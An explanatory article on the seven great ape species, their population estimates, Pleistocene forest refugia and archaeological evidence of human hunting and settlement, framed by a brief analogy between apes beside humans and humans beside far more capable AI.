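# Great apes in forest refuges, their decline under human land use, and the hope of a human niche beside AI

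## The great apes and the question they raise about humans and AI

The great apes, humankind's closest living relatives, are the chimpanzee, the bonobo, two species of gorilla and three of orangutan. Biologists place humans in the same family, but in conservation writing "great apes" usually means the other seven species. Four of these live in Africa and three in Southeast Asia, nearly all of them in tropical forest, and all seven have lost habitat to people.

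Great apes also appear in writing about artificial intelligence. They are the closest living example of large-brained animals that share the world with a far more capable relative, and writers have drawn opposite lessons from them. Some take the apes' decline as a warning of what could happen to humans alongside more capable machines, while others point out that the apes have survived.

### The seven species

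Chimpanzees have the widest range, from Senegal to Tanzania, and live in both rainforest and dry woodland. They eat mainly ripe fruit, along with leaves, insects and occasionally monkeys, and they make tools, such as the stems they use to fish for termites. Some live very close to people. *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes* (Mitani, Abwe and colleagues, 2024) shows chimpanzees feeding on a farmer's maize, crossing roads and nesting in eucalyptus trees, which are not native to Africa.

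The bonobo looks like a slighter chimpanzee. It lives only in the Democratic Republic of Congo, south of the Congo River, which separates it from chimpanzees to the north. It too eats mainly fruit, with a good share of herbs from the forest floor. Female bonobos hold high rank, and neighbouring groups often mingle where chimpanzees would fight.

Gorillas are the largest primates and spend most of the day on the ground. The western gorilla lives in lowland forest and swamp from the Nigerian border to Angola, and eats leaves, shoots and, when available, fruit. The eastern gorilla has two subspecies. Grauer's gorilla lives in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The mountain gorilla lives on the Virunga volcanoes, where that country meets Rwanda and Uganda, and in Uganda's Bwindi forest. Little fruit grows high on the volcanoes. Vegetation makes up more than 90% of the mountain gorilla's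 diet, according to a Ugandan wildlife official in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

Orangutans are the only great apes in Asia and the most tree-dwelling of all great apes. Adults forage mostly alone, eating leaves and bark when they can't find fruit. A female gives birth only once every six to nine years, the slowest pace of any great ape, according to Inside Climate News' *The World's Rarest Great Ape Is Worse Off Than We Thought* (2026). The Bornean orangutan rarely lives above 500 metres, according to *Pongo pygmaeus (Bornean Orangutan)*, its 2016 entry on the Red List of threatened species by Ancrenaz, Gumal and colleagues. The Sumatran orangutan ranges higher, and about nine in ten live in the Leuser Ecosystem, a block of forest in the north of the island. The Tapanuli orangutan has frizzier hair and a smaller skull than its Sumatran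 neighbour, and zoologists recognised it as a separate species only in 2017. Its main home is Batang Toru, a tract of steep forest about the size of Los Angeles. In September 2025 researchers confirmed another group in a peat swamp about 32 kilometres to the west, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026).

### How many remain

Most totals for wild apes start from nests. Apes fold branches into a fresh bed to sleep in, and surveyors who would seldom see the animals can count the beds. Hadi, Siregar and colleagues, in *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans* (2026), did this across the known ranges of both Sumatran species. Between 2021 and 2023 their teams walked 208 straight lines through the forest, 198 kilometres in all, and recorded the nests they could see. After correcting for nests that observers miss, they turned nests into animals with a short formula:

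orangutans per km² = nests per km² ÷ (*p* × *r* × *t*)

Here *p* is the share of animals that build nests (0.89, since infants sleep with their mothers), *r* is the number of nests a builder makes in a day (1.8), and *t* is the number of days before a nest rots away. In peat swamp *t* is about 285 days, so each orangutan accounts for about 456 standing nests. In forest at elevations of 300 to 1,000 metres, *t* is about 143 days, and each orangutan accounts for about 229.

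The estimate therefore depends heavily on *t*. An earlier study at Batang Toru had measured it at 501.5 days. Hadi and colleagues did not apply that value broadly, because they wanted their results to be comparable with the previous survey, which had not done so either. Using the longer time would cut the estimate by half or more wherever it was applied in Batang Toru's hills. The survey's figure is the best available for the rarest great ape, but its precision depends partly on convention.

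African surveys are also difficult because gorillas and chimpanzees often share a range. The *Abundance Annex* to *State of the Apes*, which lists ape numbers by site, warns that surveyors cannot always tell which species built a nest. Many of its entries for Gabon count both species together.

| Species | Range | Latest total | Date of the data | Red List status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Equatorial Africa, from Senegal to Tanzania | roughly 345,000–470,000 | 2016 assessment | Endangered |
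| Bonobo | Democratic Republic of Congo, south of the Congo River | at least 15,000 | 2008–2018 | Endangered |
| Western gorilla | Nigeria and Cameroon to Angola | about 362,000 | 2013 | Critically Endangered |
| Eastern gorilla | Eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda, Uganda | under 7,000 Grauer's and over 1,000 mountain gorillas | 2026 assessment | Critically Endangered |
| Bornean orangutan | Borneo | about 134,000 | 1999–2015 | Critically Endangered |
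| Sumatran orangutan | Northern Sumatra | 11,694 | 2021–2023 | Critically Endangered |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Batang Toru and one nearby swamp, northern Sumatra | 716, then about 650 after a cyclone | 2021–2023; November 2025 | Critically Endangered |

These numbers differ in age and kind. The chimpanzee range is the sum of separate estimates for four subspecies in the 2016 Red List assessment. The western gorilla total is a statistical model's prediction from surveys that ended in 2013. It excludes the Cross River gorilla, a subspecies on the border of Nigeria and Cameroon that would add only a few hundred. The bonobo figure is a minimum based on the *Abundance Annex*, which lists more than 5,000 animals in each of three areas. The true total may be well above their sum.

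The Bornean figure is the sum of the estimates for three subspecies in *Asian Great Ape Population Decline by Taxon, in Descending Order of Abundance*, which takes them from a 2018 analysis. A much lower figure of 47,000 also circulates, but it is a forecast for 2025 that Scientific American's *Bornean Orangutan Now Critically Endangered* reported in 2016. A decade's losses alone would not easily explain the gap between the two figures.

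A higher population estimate does not always mean there are more apes. In 2016, Discover Wildlife's *Giant panda population on the rise while eastern gorillas face extinction* put the whole eastern gorilla species at fewer than 5,000. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) puts Grauer's gorilla alone at just under 7,000, though it also estimates that this subspecies shrank by roughly 60% in about twenty years. The figure is higher because newer surveys found animals that earlier ones had missed. Mountain gorillas, however, have increased. Their last published total, 1,063, combines censuses from 2015 and 2018, and the Ugandan official told Xinhua that preliminary data from a new census show further growth.

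The survey was out of date on the Tapanuli orangutan before it appeared. Cyclone Senyar set off landslides across Batang Toru in November 2025. Scientists overlaid satellite images of the scars on maps of orangutan density and estimated 58 deaths, about 7% of the species, assuming that no animal in the path of a slide survived, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* (2026). The remaining 650 or so do not include the group in the peat swamp, which researchers found after the survey ended.

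The last column gives each species' grade on the Red List, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) uses to rank species by their risk of extinction. Critically Endangered is the last grade before extinction in the wild. Five of the seven species were still Critically Endangered in December 2025, when allAfrica's *Great Apes Are Humans' Closest Relatives, but Many Are Endangered* appeared. The grade depends on how fast a population is falling as well as on its size, as the western gorilla shows. A subspecies can also have a lower risk grade than its species, as the mountain gorilla has had since the IUCN moved it down to Endangered in 2018.

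### Niche and competitive exclusion

A niche is the set of conditions and resources on which a population lives. For an ape, that means a climate it can tolerate, trees to sleep in, and food it can find and digest through the worst months of the year. Competitive exclusion is the disappearance of one population because another takes the same limiting resource more effectively. A resource is limiting when it is scarce enough to hold a population's numbers down. Air is not limiting in this sense, so two species can share it indefinitely without harming each other.

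Chimpanzees and gorillas share forests in central Africa, and both eat a lot of ripe fruit in good months. If they could eat nothing else, each species would need a certain density of fruit to raise enough young to replace the animals that died. The species that needed less would keep growing in number after the other had begun to shrink. It would eventually eat the fruit down to a level at which its rival could not live, without having to attack or even meet it.

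In real forests, gorillas and chimpanzees both persist, in large part because their diets separate when fruit runs short. Gorillas can digest leaves, stems and bark well enough to live on them for weeks. Chimpanzees do this much less well, so they break up into small parties and keep searching for what fruit there is. The two species' diets still overlap, and each probably leaves the other somewhat worse off, but neither prevents the other from getting through the lean season.

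An ape beside a farmer is in another position, because the farmer wants the ground under the fig tree rather than the figs. Clearing that ground removes all the ape's foods at once, along with the trees it sleeps in, so a different diet does not protect the ape. Land-use conversion, the replacement of forest by fields, plantations, mines, roads or settlements, can therefore empty a niche without any competition for food.

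### The puzzle and the hope

A hundred thousand years ago, *Homo sapiens* was one of several hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, their relatives the Denisovans lived further east, and at least two small-bodied species lived on islands of Southeast Asia. None of them has left secure traces from the last 30,000 years. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, made fire and hunted big game. Researchers still dispute why they died out. Proposed causes include climate, small numbers, competition with *Homo sapiens* and absorption through interbreeding. Yet chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, with brains about a third the size or less, survived the same period.

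The obvious explanation is that the apes lived where people did not, and their present distribution fits this. An Africa-wide assessment found that roads, human population density and national income predict ape numbers better than forest cover does, according to Lab Manager's *Great Ape Assessment Reveals Human Activity Is Greatest Driver of Ape Abundance*. On Sumatra, Hadi and colleagues found that human population density and forest structure are the two strongest predictors of where orangutans live. Some of the densest orangutan populations are in peat swamps. According to Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026), the survey team suspects, but has not tested, that swamps offer steadier food and that people have historically settled and hunted less there.

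However, a map of today's apes cannot settle what happened in the Ice Age. Apes would also be most common far from people if they had once lived among them and people had since killed off the nearer ones. The idea of a niche suggests a rival explanation for why apes survived and Neanderthals did not. Neanderthals hunted the same animals as the people who replaced them, while no ape depended on anything that those people needed very much. Living far from people and not competing with them for much would each have kept apes alive, but these protections would fail in different circumstances.

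Most of what kept people and apes apart has gone. Roads and logging have opened remote forest to hunters, farms have followed, and most great apes now live outside protected areas, as Mitani and colleagues report. Sumatra is an exception, with 82% of its orangutans in formally protected forest. When people and apes come into conflict, "inevitably the apes will lose", Mitani says in an interview with Sherburne (2024), in *New methods of conservation needed to prevent the extinction of great apes*.

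The hope is that humans could keep a place of their own beside AI far more capable than they are. People would still have land, food and a life they recognised as theirs, even if AI systems did most of the world's work and made most of its decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the opposite worry the gorilla problem.

Such a place is a protected niche, meaning a place and livelihood that a weaker population keeps beside a stronger one. It might last for any of four reasons.

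- Neglect: the stronger party has no use for the place, as with a peat swamp before anyone thinks of draining it for oil palm.
- Usefulness: the stronger party gains from the weaker one, as Ugandan villages do when they receive a share of what tourists pay to see gorillas.
- Concern: the stronger party cares what happens to the weaker one, whether or not it gains by it.
- Own power: the stronger party would pay a price for taking the place, because the weaker one can resist or retaliate.

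## Refuge from climate and refuge from people

In writing about great apes, "forest refugia" can mean two things. A climatic refugium is an area that stayed habitable for a species while the climate made the surroundings unsuitable. A refuge from people is an area where a species survives because people are absent, are few, or do it little harm. One patch of forest can be both, but a climate that stayed suitable for apes does not mean that people stayed away. For example, people may have hunted throughout an ice age in a wet valley where fig trees survived.

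The idea that apes survived because they lived away from people depends on refuges from people, but most research on ape refugia is about refuges from climate.

### How the forests shrank and spread

Ecologists first used the word "refugium" in the mid-twentieth century, when studying how North American plants retreated during the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, roughly 21,000 years ago. Blinkhorn, Timbrell and colleagues explain in *Evaluating refugia in recent human evolution in Africa* (2022) that a species' range contracts under climatic stress to the places where its habitat persists, then expands when conditions improve. Populations that lose contact in the meantime diverge genetically.

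In tropical Africa the stress was mainly drought. Less water evaporated from the colder seas, so less rain fell on land, and grassland and dry woodland replaced forest. Much of the remaining forest was in separate patches on wet mountain slopes, near the coast and along rivers. These patches spread and rejoined when the climate became warmer and wetter. This cycle repeated many times during the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. In Mongabay's *Scientists look to chimps past to gauge their future under climate change* (2021), the ecologist Christopher Barratt compares refugia to reservoirs that refill neighbouring areas.

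Gorillas probably went through such a cycle. *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics* proposes that western and eastern gorillas had separated before the Last Glacial Maximum, and that shrinking forest then reduced both populations and cut off the gorillas of Bwindi from other eastern gorillas. In this account, eastern gorillas spread westward in the humid period that followed, and some interbred with the ancestors of today's Cross River gorillas. Later, eastern Africa dried out and their numbers fell again.

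The pattern was different in Southeast Asia, where the sea fell by about 120 metres because ice sheets held so much water, and Sumatra, Borneo and Java became part of the mainland. The climate there was cooler and in places drier, and open woodland or grassland replaced some of the rainforest, though researchers disagree about how much. At the same time, forest could spread onto the exposed seabed. When the ice melted, the sea covered that land and turned the orangutans' range into islands, so orangutans could lose habitat in warm periods too.

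A refugium for one species may be useless to another. *Identifying late Pleistocene and Holocene refugia for baboons* (Blinkhorn, Zinner and colleagues, 2025) models where baboons could have lived over the past 130,000 years, in steps of 1,000 years. The olive baboon's potential range was largest at the Last Glacial Maximum, at about 11 million square kilometres, when forest apes were losing habitat. Other baboon species had their largest and smallest potential ranges at other times. Comparing only today with the Last Glacial Maximum would have missed most of these extremes, so the team counted an area as a refugium only if it stayed habitable in every step.

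### Mapping the chimpanzee's refugia

In *Quantitative estimates of glacial refugia for chimpanzees* (2021), Barratt, Lester and colleagues had applied a similar method, starting with places where surveyors had recorded chimpanzees. Such records cluster around research stations, so the team thinned the records to 1,677 locations to stop a few well-studied forests from dominating the result.

The team then used six variables, drawn from estimates of temperature, rainfall and human population density, to fit a model that scores any place by how closely it resembles those where chimpanzees live. They applied the model to 62 snapshots of past conditions, spaced 1,000 to 4,000 years apart and reaching back 120,000 years, to the last warm period before the present one. This gave every grid cell, about five kilometres across, a suitability score for each snapshot.

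Finally, the team mapped habitat stability, or how consistently each place had stayed suitable over the whole period. They calculated it in three ways and compared the results with the forest refugia earlier researchers had proposed. The stable areas largely matched the proposed refugia but extended beyond them by up to about 60,000 square kilometres, roughly twice the area of Belgium. The stable areas also have more species of figs and palms today, both important chimpanzee foods. This supports the map because the model used no data on either plant.

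The map is much weaker evidence about people. Estimates of human density were available only for the last 12,000 years, and the team extrapolated backward from them to cover the earlier nine-tenths of the period. The human part of the model therefore provides no independent evidence of where Ice Age hunters lived. A stable area on the map is one where conditions probably stayed right for chimpanzees, but archaeological evidence is needed to determine whether people lived there too.

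There is some reason to expect that they did. In a 2022 study, Blinkhorn and colleagues looked for places in Africa that stayed habitable for *Homo sapiens* between 130,000 and 10,000 years ago. They took the range of rainfall that 235 recorded groups of mobile hunter-gatherers lived with and identified areas that had always stayed within it. About 66% of the continent, including most of sub-Saharan Africa, stayed within the range covering 95% of the conditions these groups experienced (127 to 3,286 millimetres a year). About 27% stayed within the narrower range covering 68% of those conditions (248 to 1,403 millimetres).

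The upper rainfall limit matters most for apes, because much of Africa's rainforest gets more than 1,403 millimetres a year. Most of the apes' forests were suitable for people under the wide definition, but many were not under the narrow one. Like the chimpanzee map, this one shows only where conditions were suitable. But both species need water, and several archaeological studies that Blinkhorn and colleagues review suggest that people also relied on access to woodland in dry periods. A drought could therefore have brought people and apes closer together.

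### Bonobos south of the river, and chimpanzees that met again

The bonobo's refugia are harder to place, because the southern Congo Basin has few direct records of past vegetation. In *The mitochondrial ancestor of bonobos and the origin of their major haplogroups*, Takemoto, Kawamoto and colleagues (2017) investigated the question using mitochondrial DNA from 154 dung samples from seven wild populations. This DNA passes only from mother to offspring, so it traces female lines of descent. The samples fell into six major lineages, all at least 380,000 years old.

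Bonobos in the east of the range are genetically closer to those in the far west than to those in between, the opposite of what mixing between neighbours alone would produce. Takemoto and colleagues explain this pattern with two areas of forest that lasted through the cold periods. One followed the Congo River around the northern edge of the range, which would have let eastern bonobos spread west without crossing the middle. The other lay in the centre of the southern basin, where a separate group of lineages developed.

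A riverside refugium is plausible because the river would have kept the ground wet. Nobody knows what sustained a forest in the centre, though one suggestion is that groundwater may have been closer to the surface there. Pollen from the seabed off the mouth of the Congo confirms that tropical forest retreated in cool periods, but it comes from the whole basin, so it can't show where patches of forest survived. The DNA is consistent with the proposed refugia but doesn't prove they existed. The argument for them doesn't depend on whether people were present.

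Related populations can also come to differ while isolated in separate refugia, then interbreed when the barriers between them open. The Dahomey Gap, a belt of dry savanna that reaches the coast in Ghana, Togo and Benin, now separates the western chimpanzee from the other three subspecies. Yet *Evidence for multiple past introgressions among chimpanzee subspecies during warming periods* (Mondanaro, Melchionna and colleagues, 2026) cites genetic work that traces up to 21% of the eastern chimpanzee's DNA outside the sex chromosomes to western chimpanzees. This movement of genes from one population into another through interbreeding is called introgression.

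To find out when the animals could have met, the team modelled the climate that suits each subspecies and projected the results back over 250,000 years. They then found the easiest route between the western chimpanzee's range and each of the others, treating unsuitable country as harder to cross. Three periods stood out as possible times of contact.

- About 163,000 years ago, in a warm spell within an ice age, chimpanzees from what are now Nigeria and Cameroon could have moved west through the Gap. Forest covered about 22% of the area then, compared with 17% in recent preindustrial times and about 6% at the Last Glacial Maximum.
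- About 99,000 years ago, western and eastern chimpanzees could have met north of the Gap, in country that was 84% savanna.
- About 7,000 years ago, western chimpanzees could have travelled east to meet central chimpanzees, again through country that was mostly savanna.

All three routes had more forest than the surrounding area, which Mondanaro and colleagues read as a sign that migrating chimpanzees kept to forest. But the model chose the routes for their resemblance to present chimpanzee habitat, so they would tend to run through forest whatever the animals did. Mondanaro and colleagues also note that favourable conditions don't prove that interbreeding took place. An earlier genetic estimate dated the flow of western genes into eastern chimpanzees to about 16,700 years ago, outside all three periods, though with a wide margin of error.

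The study still weakens the case that apes lived only in closed forest until modern times. Some chimpanzee populations probably crossed open country when the climate allowed it, and most accounts of early human life place people in open country. However, the habitat models used only climate variables, so the study can't show whether the chimpanzees met people there.

### Refugee species

An animal that escapes people may end up in habitat that suits it badly. Kerley, Kowalczyk and Cromsigt (2012), in *Conservation implications of the refugee species concept and the European bison*, define a refugee species as one that can no longer reach its best habitat and is confined to poorer habitat, where it lives at lower density and survives and breeds less successfully. Such a species is hard to recognise because biologists who study it will naturally assume that the habitat where they find it is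 the one that suits it best.

Kerley and colleagues use the example of the European bison, which has the teeth, diet and ancestry of a grazer from open country, and whose newborn calves behave like those of one. They propose that forest replaced much of the steppe after the last ice age, while growing human pressure drove bison out of the remaining open land. Managers, who have long thought of bison as forest animals, then kept them in forests.

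Researchers who had reconstructed the bison's former range disputed the proposal. Their reply, *Refugee species* (2012), found no evidence that human pressure had determined where bison lived before 8,000 years ago. *European Bison as a Refugee Species* (Bocherens, Hofman-Kamińska and colleagues, 2015) later tested the idea using carbon and nitrogen in old bones, whose proportions reflect what an animal ate and where. It concluded that bison soon after the ice age used much more open habitats than bison do today. This supports the idea of a refugee species but does not by itself separate the effect of people from that of spreading forest.

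The same problem affects the ape models. If people have already removed chimpanzees from some of their best habitat, a model fitted to the remaining animals will underestimate how suitable that habitat is, both now and in the past. A model trained on present locations will also usually rate those locations highly, so its results only weakly support Mondanaro and colleagues' argument that every chimpanzee subspecies lives in its most suitable habitat today.

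A much larger study, *Ecological marginalization is widespread and increases extinction risk in mammals* (Britnell, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), examined how common the problem is. The team compared the ranges of 4,785 land mammal species with the ranges they would probably have without human pressure, and found that 627 had lost part of their range. They described the conditions in each species' old and new ranges by temperature, rainfall, altitude and slope, and measured how far the new conditions lay from the centre of the old ones.

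Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how varied a species' conditions used to be. With only one variable it reduces to

distance = |present value − historical mean| ÷ historical standard deviation

Suppose a species once lived at an average of 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. A surviving population at 24°C would be 2 standard deviations from that average, a distance of 2. If the species had always lived across a wider range of temperatures, with a standard deviation of 4°C, the distance would be only 1. The full version combines several variables and accounts for the links between them, such as temperature falling with altitude.

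Species that had lost more of their range had generally moved further from the centre of their old conditions. About 66% of the 627 species had shifted towards extremes of temperature and 75% towards extremes of rainfall, according to the University of Manchester's *Hundreds of mammal species are being pushed toward extinction*. One exception was Grevy's zebra, which lost about 90% of its range but contracted towards the centre of its niche. Species at the margins of their old niche had a higher risk of extinction, even after the team allowed for how much range they had lost. Living at the geographical edge of the old range made no clear difference to that risk.

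The association is modest. The model that contained it explained about a fifth of the variation in risk, and its measure of niches used climate and terrain but not food or predators. Britnell and colleagues suggest that the association arises because farmers and settlers take flat, fertile, well-watered land, and governments tend to create parks on what is left. People's neglect of the land they value least can protect a species there, but that land is often poor for the species too.

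### Savanna chimpanzees, mountain gorillas and orangutans

Savanna chimpanzees look like a possible refugee species, partly because they live at low density. At Fongoli in southeastern Senegal, the dry season lasts more than seven months and the temperature can pass 40°C, according to *New evidence on the tool-assisted hunting exhibited by chimpanzees*. About 31 chimpanzees use at least 63 square kilometres there, a density of at most about one per two square kilometres. The density in the Issa Valley in western Tanzania is about one per four square kilometres, by the estimate in *A comparative molecular survey of malaria prevalence among Eastern chimpanzee populations*.

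Low density alone does not show that people pushed chimpanzees into savanna. Western and eastern chimpanzees both have a climatic niche that extends into dry, seasonal country, and the Fongoli community stayed between 29 and 36 members from 2005 to 2014. Savanna may be the sparsely populated edge of a habitat they have used for a very long time. To call them refugees, researchers would need evidence that the same population once occupied better habitat and that people closed that habitat to it.

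The two sites also differ in how well they protect chimpanzees from people. *Multi-isotope analysis reconstructs termite feeding in chimpanzees* describes Issa as remote, with the nearest town about 70 kilometres away and only modest human influence, although some illegal hunting and logging occur. Fongoli has gold mining, timber cutting and farming. People there also gather the fruit of *Saba senegalensis*, a major chimpanzee food, to sell in cities, according to *Gastrointestinal parasites in West African chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus) in Fongoli*. People use Fongoli despite its heat and drought, and chimpanzees still live there.

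The evidence of displacement is more direct for the mountain gorilla. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* reports that people destroyed most of the mixed forest on the lower slopes of Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park, especially in the 1950s and 1960s. The gorillas moved up to ground where the temperature can drop to freezing, according to *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif*. Only one small fragment of the lower forest remains in the Rwandan park.

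Even so, the clearing probably does not fully explain why these gorillas live in the mountains. A colonial-era account, *Mountain gorilla and its habitat in the Birunga volcanoes*, already placed the Virunga gorillas only at 8,000 feet (about 2,440 metres) and above, although farmers may have cleared lower ground before then. Other eastern gorillas live lower down. Those at Bwindi range from 1,160 to 2,600 metres, and some Grauer's gorillas live below 1,300 metres, as *Arboreal signals in the skeletal proportions of the Gorilla foot* reports. Eastern gorillas in general therefore do not need to live as high as the Virunga gorillas do.

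It is less clear whether the high ground is worse for them. Nearly all the Virunga gorillas' foods are available throughout the year, while Bwindi's gorillas take 10 to 15% of their diet as fruit, whose supply is seasonal and harder to predict, according to *Dispersal and reproductive careers of male mountain gorillas*. An animal that can live on leaves and stems may do as well on colder ground with a steadier food supply. The subspecies' recent growth doesn't show that its habitat is good, because intensive protection could raise numbers even in poor habitat. Britnell and colleagues use the term "partial refugee" for a species with some key populations in poor habitat. The term may fit the gorillas on the Rwandan side, but calling the whole subspecies a refugee would require evidence that they survive or breed less well at high altitude.

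The best evidence for orangutans comes from outside their present range. Their fossils have been found in southern China, mainland Southeast Asia and Java, as well as Sumatra and Borneo, and some lay among the remains of animals that lived in partly open woodland. Someone who knew only today's orangutans would think they could live only in rainforest. A gibbon species on the border of China and Vietnam could be misjudged in the same way. It now survives in a single place, but *Morphometric characterization of Holocene mandibles expands the ecological baseline* shows that one of its former sites was lower and less steep than the places where it lasted into living memory.

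Fossils show that orangutans once lived in more kinds of habitat than they do now. Even if they are refugees from this wider range, their high density in Sumatra's peat swamps suggests that not all of their remaining habitat is poor. To learn whether climate or people reduced their range, researchers have to find out where people were and what they hunted.

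## Whether people left the apes' forests alone

If apes survived because people stayed out of tropical forest, the oldest traces of people there should be recent. Until 2025, the earliest secure evidence of people living in African rainforest was only about 18,000 years old. Archaeologists had found much older stone tools in regions that are rainforest today, but could not show that forest grew there when people made them.

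### An African rainforest 150,000 years ago

*Humans in Africa's wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago* (Ben Arous, Blinkhorn and colleagues, 2025) provided that evidence from Bété I, a quarry site about 20 kilometres north of Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire. An Ivorian and Russian team dug there between 1982 and 1993 and recovered stone tools from several metres down. In 2020 the new team located the old trench, cut back its walls and sampled the top 5.65 metres.

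The site held no bone, so the team dated grains of quartz in the soil. Natural radioactivity in the ground pushes electrons in quartz into traps, where they build up at a steady rate. Sunlight empties the traps, so the build-up starts afresh when new sediment covers a grain. The age then follows from a simple division:

years since burial = radiation dose stored in the grain ÷ dose received per year

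A grain that had stored 150 units at one unit every thousand years would have been buried for 150,000 years. The team measured the stored dose in two ways. In optically stimulated luminescence, light releases the trapped electrons and the grain glows. Electron spin resonance detects the electrons while they are still trapped. Luminescence gave an age of 146,000 years, give or take 9,000, for the level of the deepest tools, and 166,000 years for sediment below them. Electron spin resonance gave older ages, but with errors so wide that they overlap the luminescence ages.

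Plant remains from the same layers came from wet forest. Between 82% and 96% of the phytoliths, microscopic silica bodies that form in plant tissue, came from trees and shrubs. This is strong evidence of forest, because grasses and palms belong to a group of plants that can produce up to 20 times as many phytoliths as trees. The pollen included some from rainforest, riverbank and swamp trees, and one sample held fragments of the flowers, which had probably fallen on the spot. Leaf waxes pointed to wetland plants. The carbon isotopes in the soil, which differ between forest plants and most tropical grasses, were in the range of African rainforest today.

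The oldest tools date from a cold, dry period when much of Africa's forest had retreated, and Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that the area may have been a rainforest refugium. If so, people were present in at least one climatic refugium in West Africa, where the western chimpanzee lives.

Quarrying destroyed Bété I soon after the team sampled it, so nobody can dig there again, and the tools disappeared during the civil war of 2011. The earlier excavators had found 1,032 stone artefacts in the lower layers, which span about 90,000 years, so people may have lived there steadily or visited only occasionally. Without bones, there is no evidence of what they hunted. The site shows that early *Homo sapiens* could live in wet forest, but not how many did or whether they killed apes.

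### Foragers and farmers in Gabon

Gabon, where gorillas and chimpanzees still share large forests, has a longer but patchier record. Braucher, Oslisly and colleagues (2022) studied an Early Stone Age site at Elarmékora, in what is now Lopé National Park. The bibliography *Lope Reserve, Gabon* lists a 1995 paper by Tutin and Oslisly whose title refers to the coexistence of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas at Lopé over 60,000 years. Further east, AFP (2025) reports that archaeologists have found traces of people from about 25,000 BC in caves near Lastourville.

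Many of these people lived beside the forest rather than deep inside it. The Bradshaw Foundation's *Human Settlement in the Middle Ogooue Valley* describes hunter-gatherers who camped on hilltops close to water during a severe drought between 30,000 and 12,000 years ago. Their throwing weapons suggest open country with long views. Some of the remaining forest also lay along rivers, so people and any apes there would have lived near each other.

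People stayed when the climate grew wetter. At Lopé 2, a hilltop site in Gabon, charcoal layers between about 10,300 and 6,800 years old contain wood from trees of mature rainforest, while the soil chemistry of the older layers indicates a mixture of forest and savanna. The people there made small stone tools, hunted with bows, and probably gathered plants in the forest. At Pahon Cave, also in Gabon, toolmaking changed little over roughly 5,000 years, according to Archaeology News Report's *Stone tool production in the African rainforest during the Late Stone Age* (2025). Foragers still live in the African rainforest, but their origins are poorly understood.

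Settled life came later and did not advance steadily. In the middle Ogooué valley, the Neolithic began about 4,500 years ago. Iron-using people arrived about 2,500 years ago, built furnaces and dug refuse pits. They arrived during a dry phase in which savanna expanded, partly through human influence. Evidence of settlement is missing from about 1,400 to 800 years ago, after which people returned.

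The effect of the first farmers on African apes is largely unknown, because archaeologists can date furnaces and pits but can't tell from them how many apes lived nearby. The gap in settlement lasted about 600 years, or some 30 gorilla generations. If people did leave, that was long enough for forest to regrow and for apes to reoccupy it. People may therefore have once used and abandoned some of the forest where apes live today.

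### The orangutan's lost range

The record in Southeast Asia includes bones, so it offers a more direct test. In *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene*, Spehar, Sheil and colleagues (2018) reviewed fossils, archaeology, genetics and behaviour to find out how people had affected orangutans. For most of the Pleistocene, several orangutan species lived across an area stretching from southern China to Java. By 12,000 years ago, before farming reached the region, orangutans remained only on Borneo and Sumatra, in about 20% of their original range.

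People were present for much of that time. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, lived in Southeast Asia for more than a million years but apparently did not hunt large animals efficiently enough to wipe them out locally. *Homo sapiens* reached the mainland at least 70,000 years ago and western Sumatra between 73,000 and 63,000 years ago. People were on Borneo's northern coast by 50,000 years ago and on Java by 40,000 years ago. They settled the forested interiors of Borneo and Sumatra in significant numbers only about 12,000 years ago, and in many places much later.

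The clearest evidence of hunting comes from Niah Cave in northern Borneo, which people used from about 50,000 to 4,000 years ago. Food remains there show that they commonly hunted orangutans towards the end of the Pleistocene, and possibly as early as 45,000 years ago. Tree-living primates, including orangutans, made up about 15% of the animal remains before 35,000 years ago and between 23% and 49% around 12,000 years ago.

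This increase coincided with better weapons. The later layers at Niah contain bone points and stingray spines that people had fixed to shafts to make light spears or arrows, which could reach animals in the canopy. Such weapons became widespread in Southeast Asia only about 12,000 years ago. The blowgun, which can hit prey more than 20 metres away, probably reached Borneo only within the last 4,000 years. Orangutans have been absent from the area around Niah since written records began.

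### Climate, hunting or both

Researchers who blame climate point to the orangutan's need for fruit. During the last ice age, forest shrank and its fruit became more seasonal. Orangutans have larger bodies and brains than gibbons or macaques, so they need more food to get through a lean season. On this account, they died out where suitable forest disappeared or survived only in small fragments. By the time forest spread again, the sea had risen and orangutans could not return to places such as the Malay Peninsula. Two fossil sites, Batu Caves in Malaysia and Punung in Java, fit this sequence, since the vegetation there became more open and orangutans then disappeared from the deposits.

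Spehar and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that climate alone explains why orangutans lost so much of their range. Orangutans had kept a wide range through earlier ice ages that changed the forest in similar ways, and some of their fossil sites were partly open woodland. At Niah, the vegetation shifted between rainforest and more open country many times in 50,000 years, but orangutans were present throughout and disappeared only after the ice age. They also often eat more kinds of food than the gibbons in the same forest, yet gibbons did not lose range on the same scale.

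People were the main new element in the last ice age. Orangutans are easy for people to hunt because they are large, slow and conspicuous, and they breed so slowly that even light hunting can shrink a population. Many other big animals, such as the moas of New Zealand and the giant lemurs of Madagascar, disappeared soon after people arrived. But people and large animals coexisted for very long periods in Africa and mainland Eurasia, which some researchers take as a sign that hunting did less damage there.

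The timing is also a problem for the hunting explanation. People lived in the region for more than 50,000 years before orangutans had lost most of their range, so human arrival alone did not cause a rapid collapse. Spehar and colleagues point to the later spread of projectile weapons, but by about the time those weapons became common, the orangutan's range had already contracted. The fossil and archaeological dates are too coarse to show which came first.

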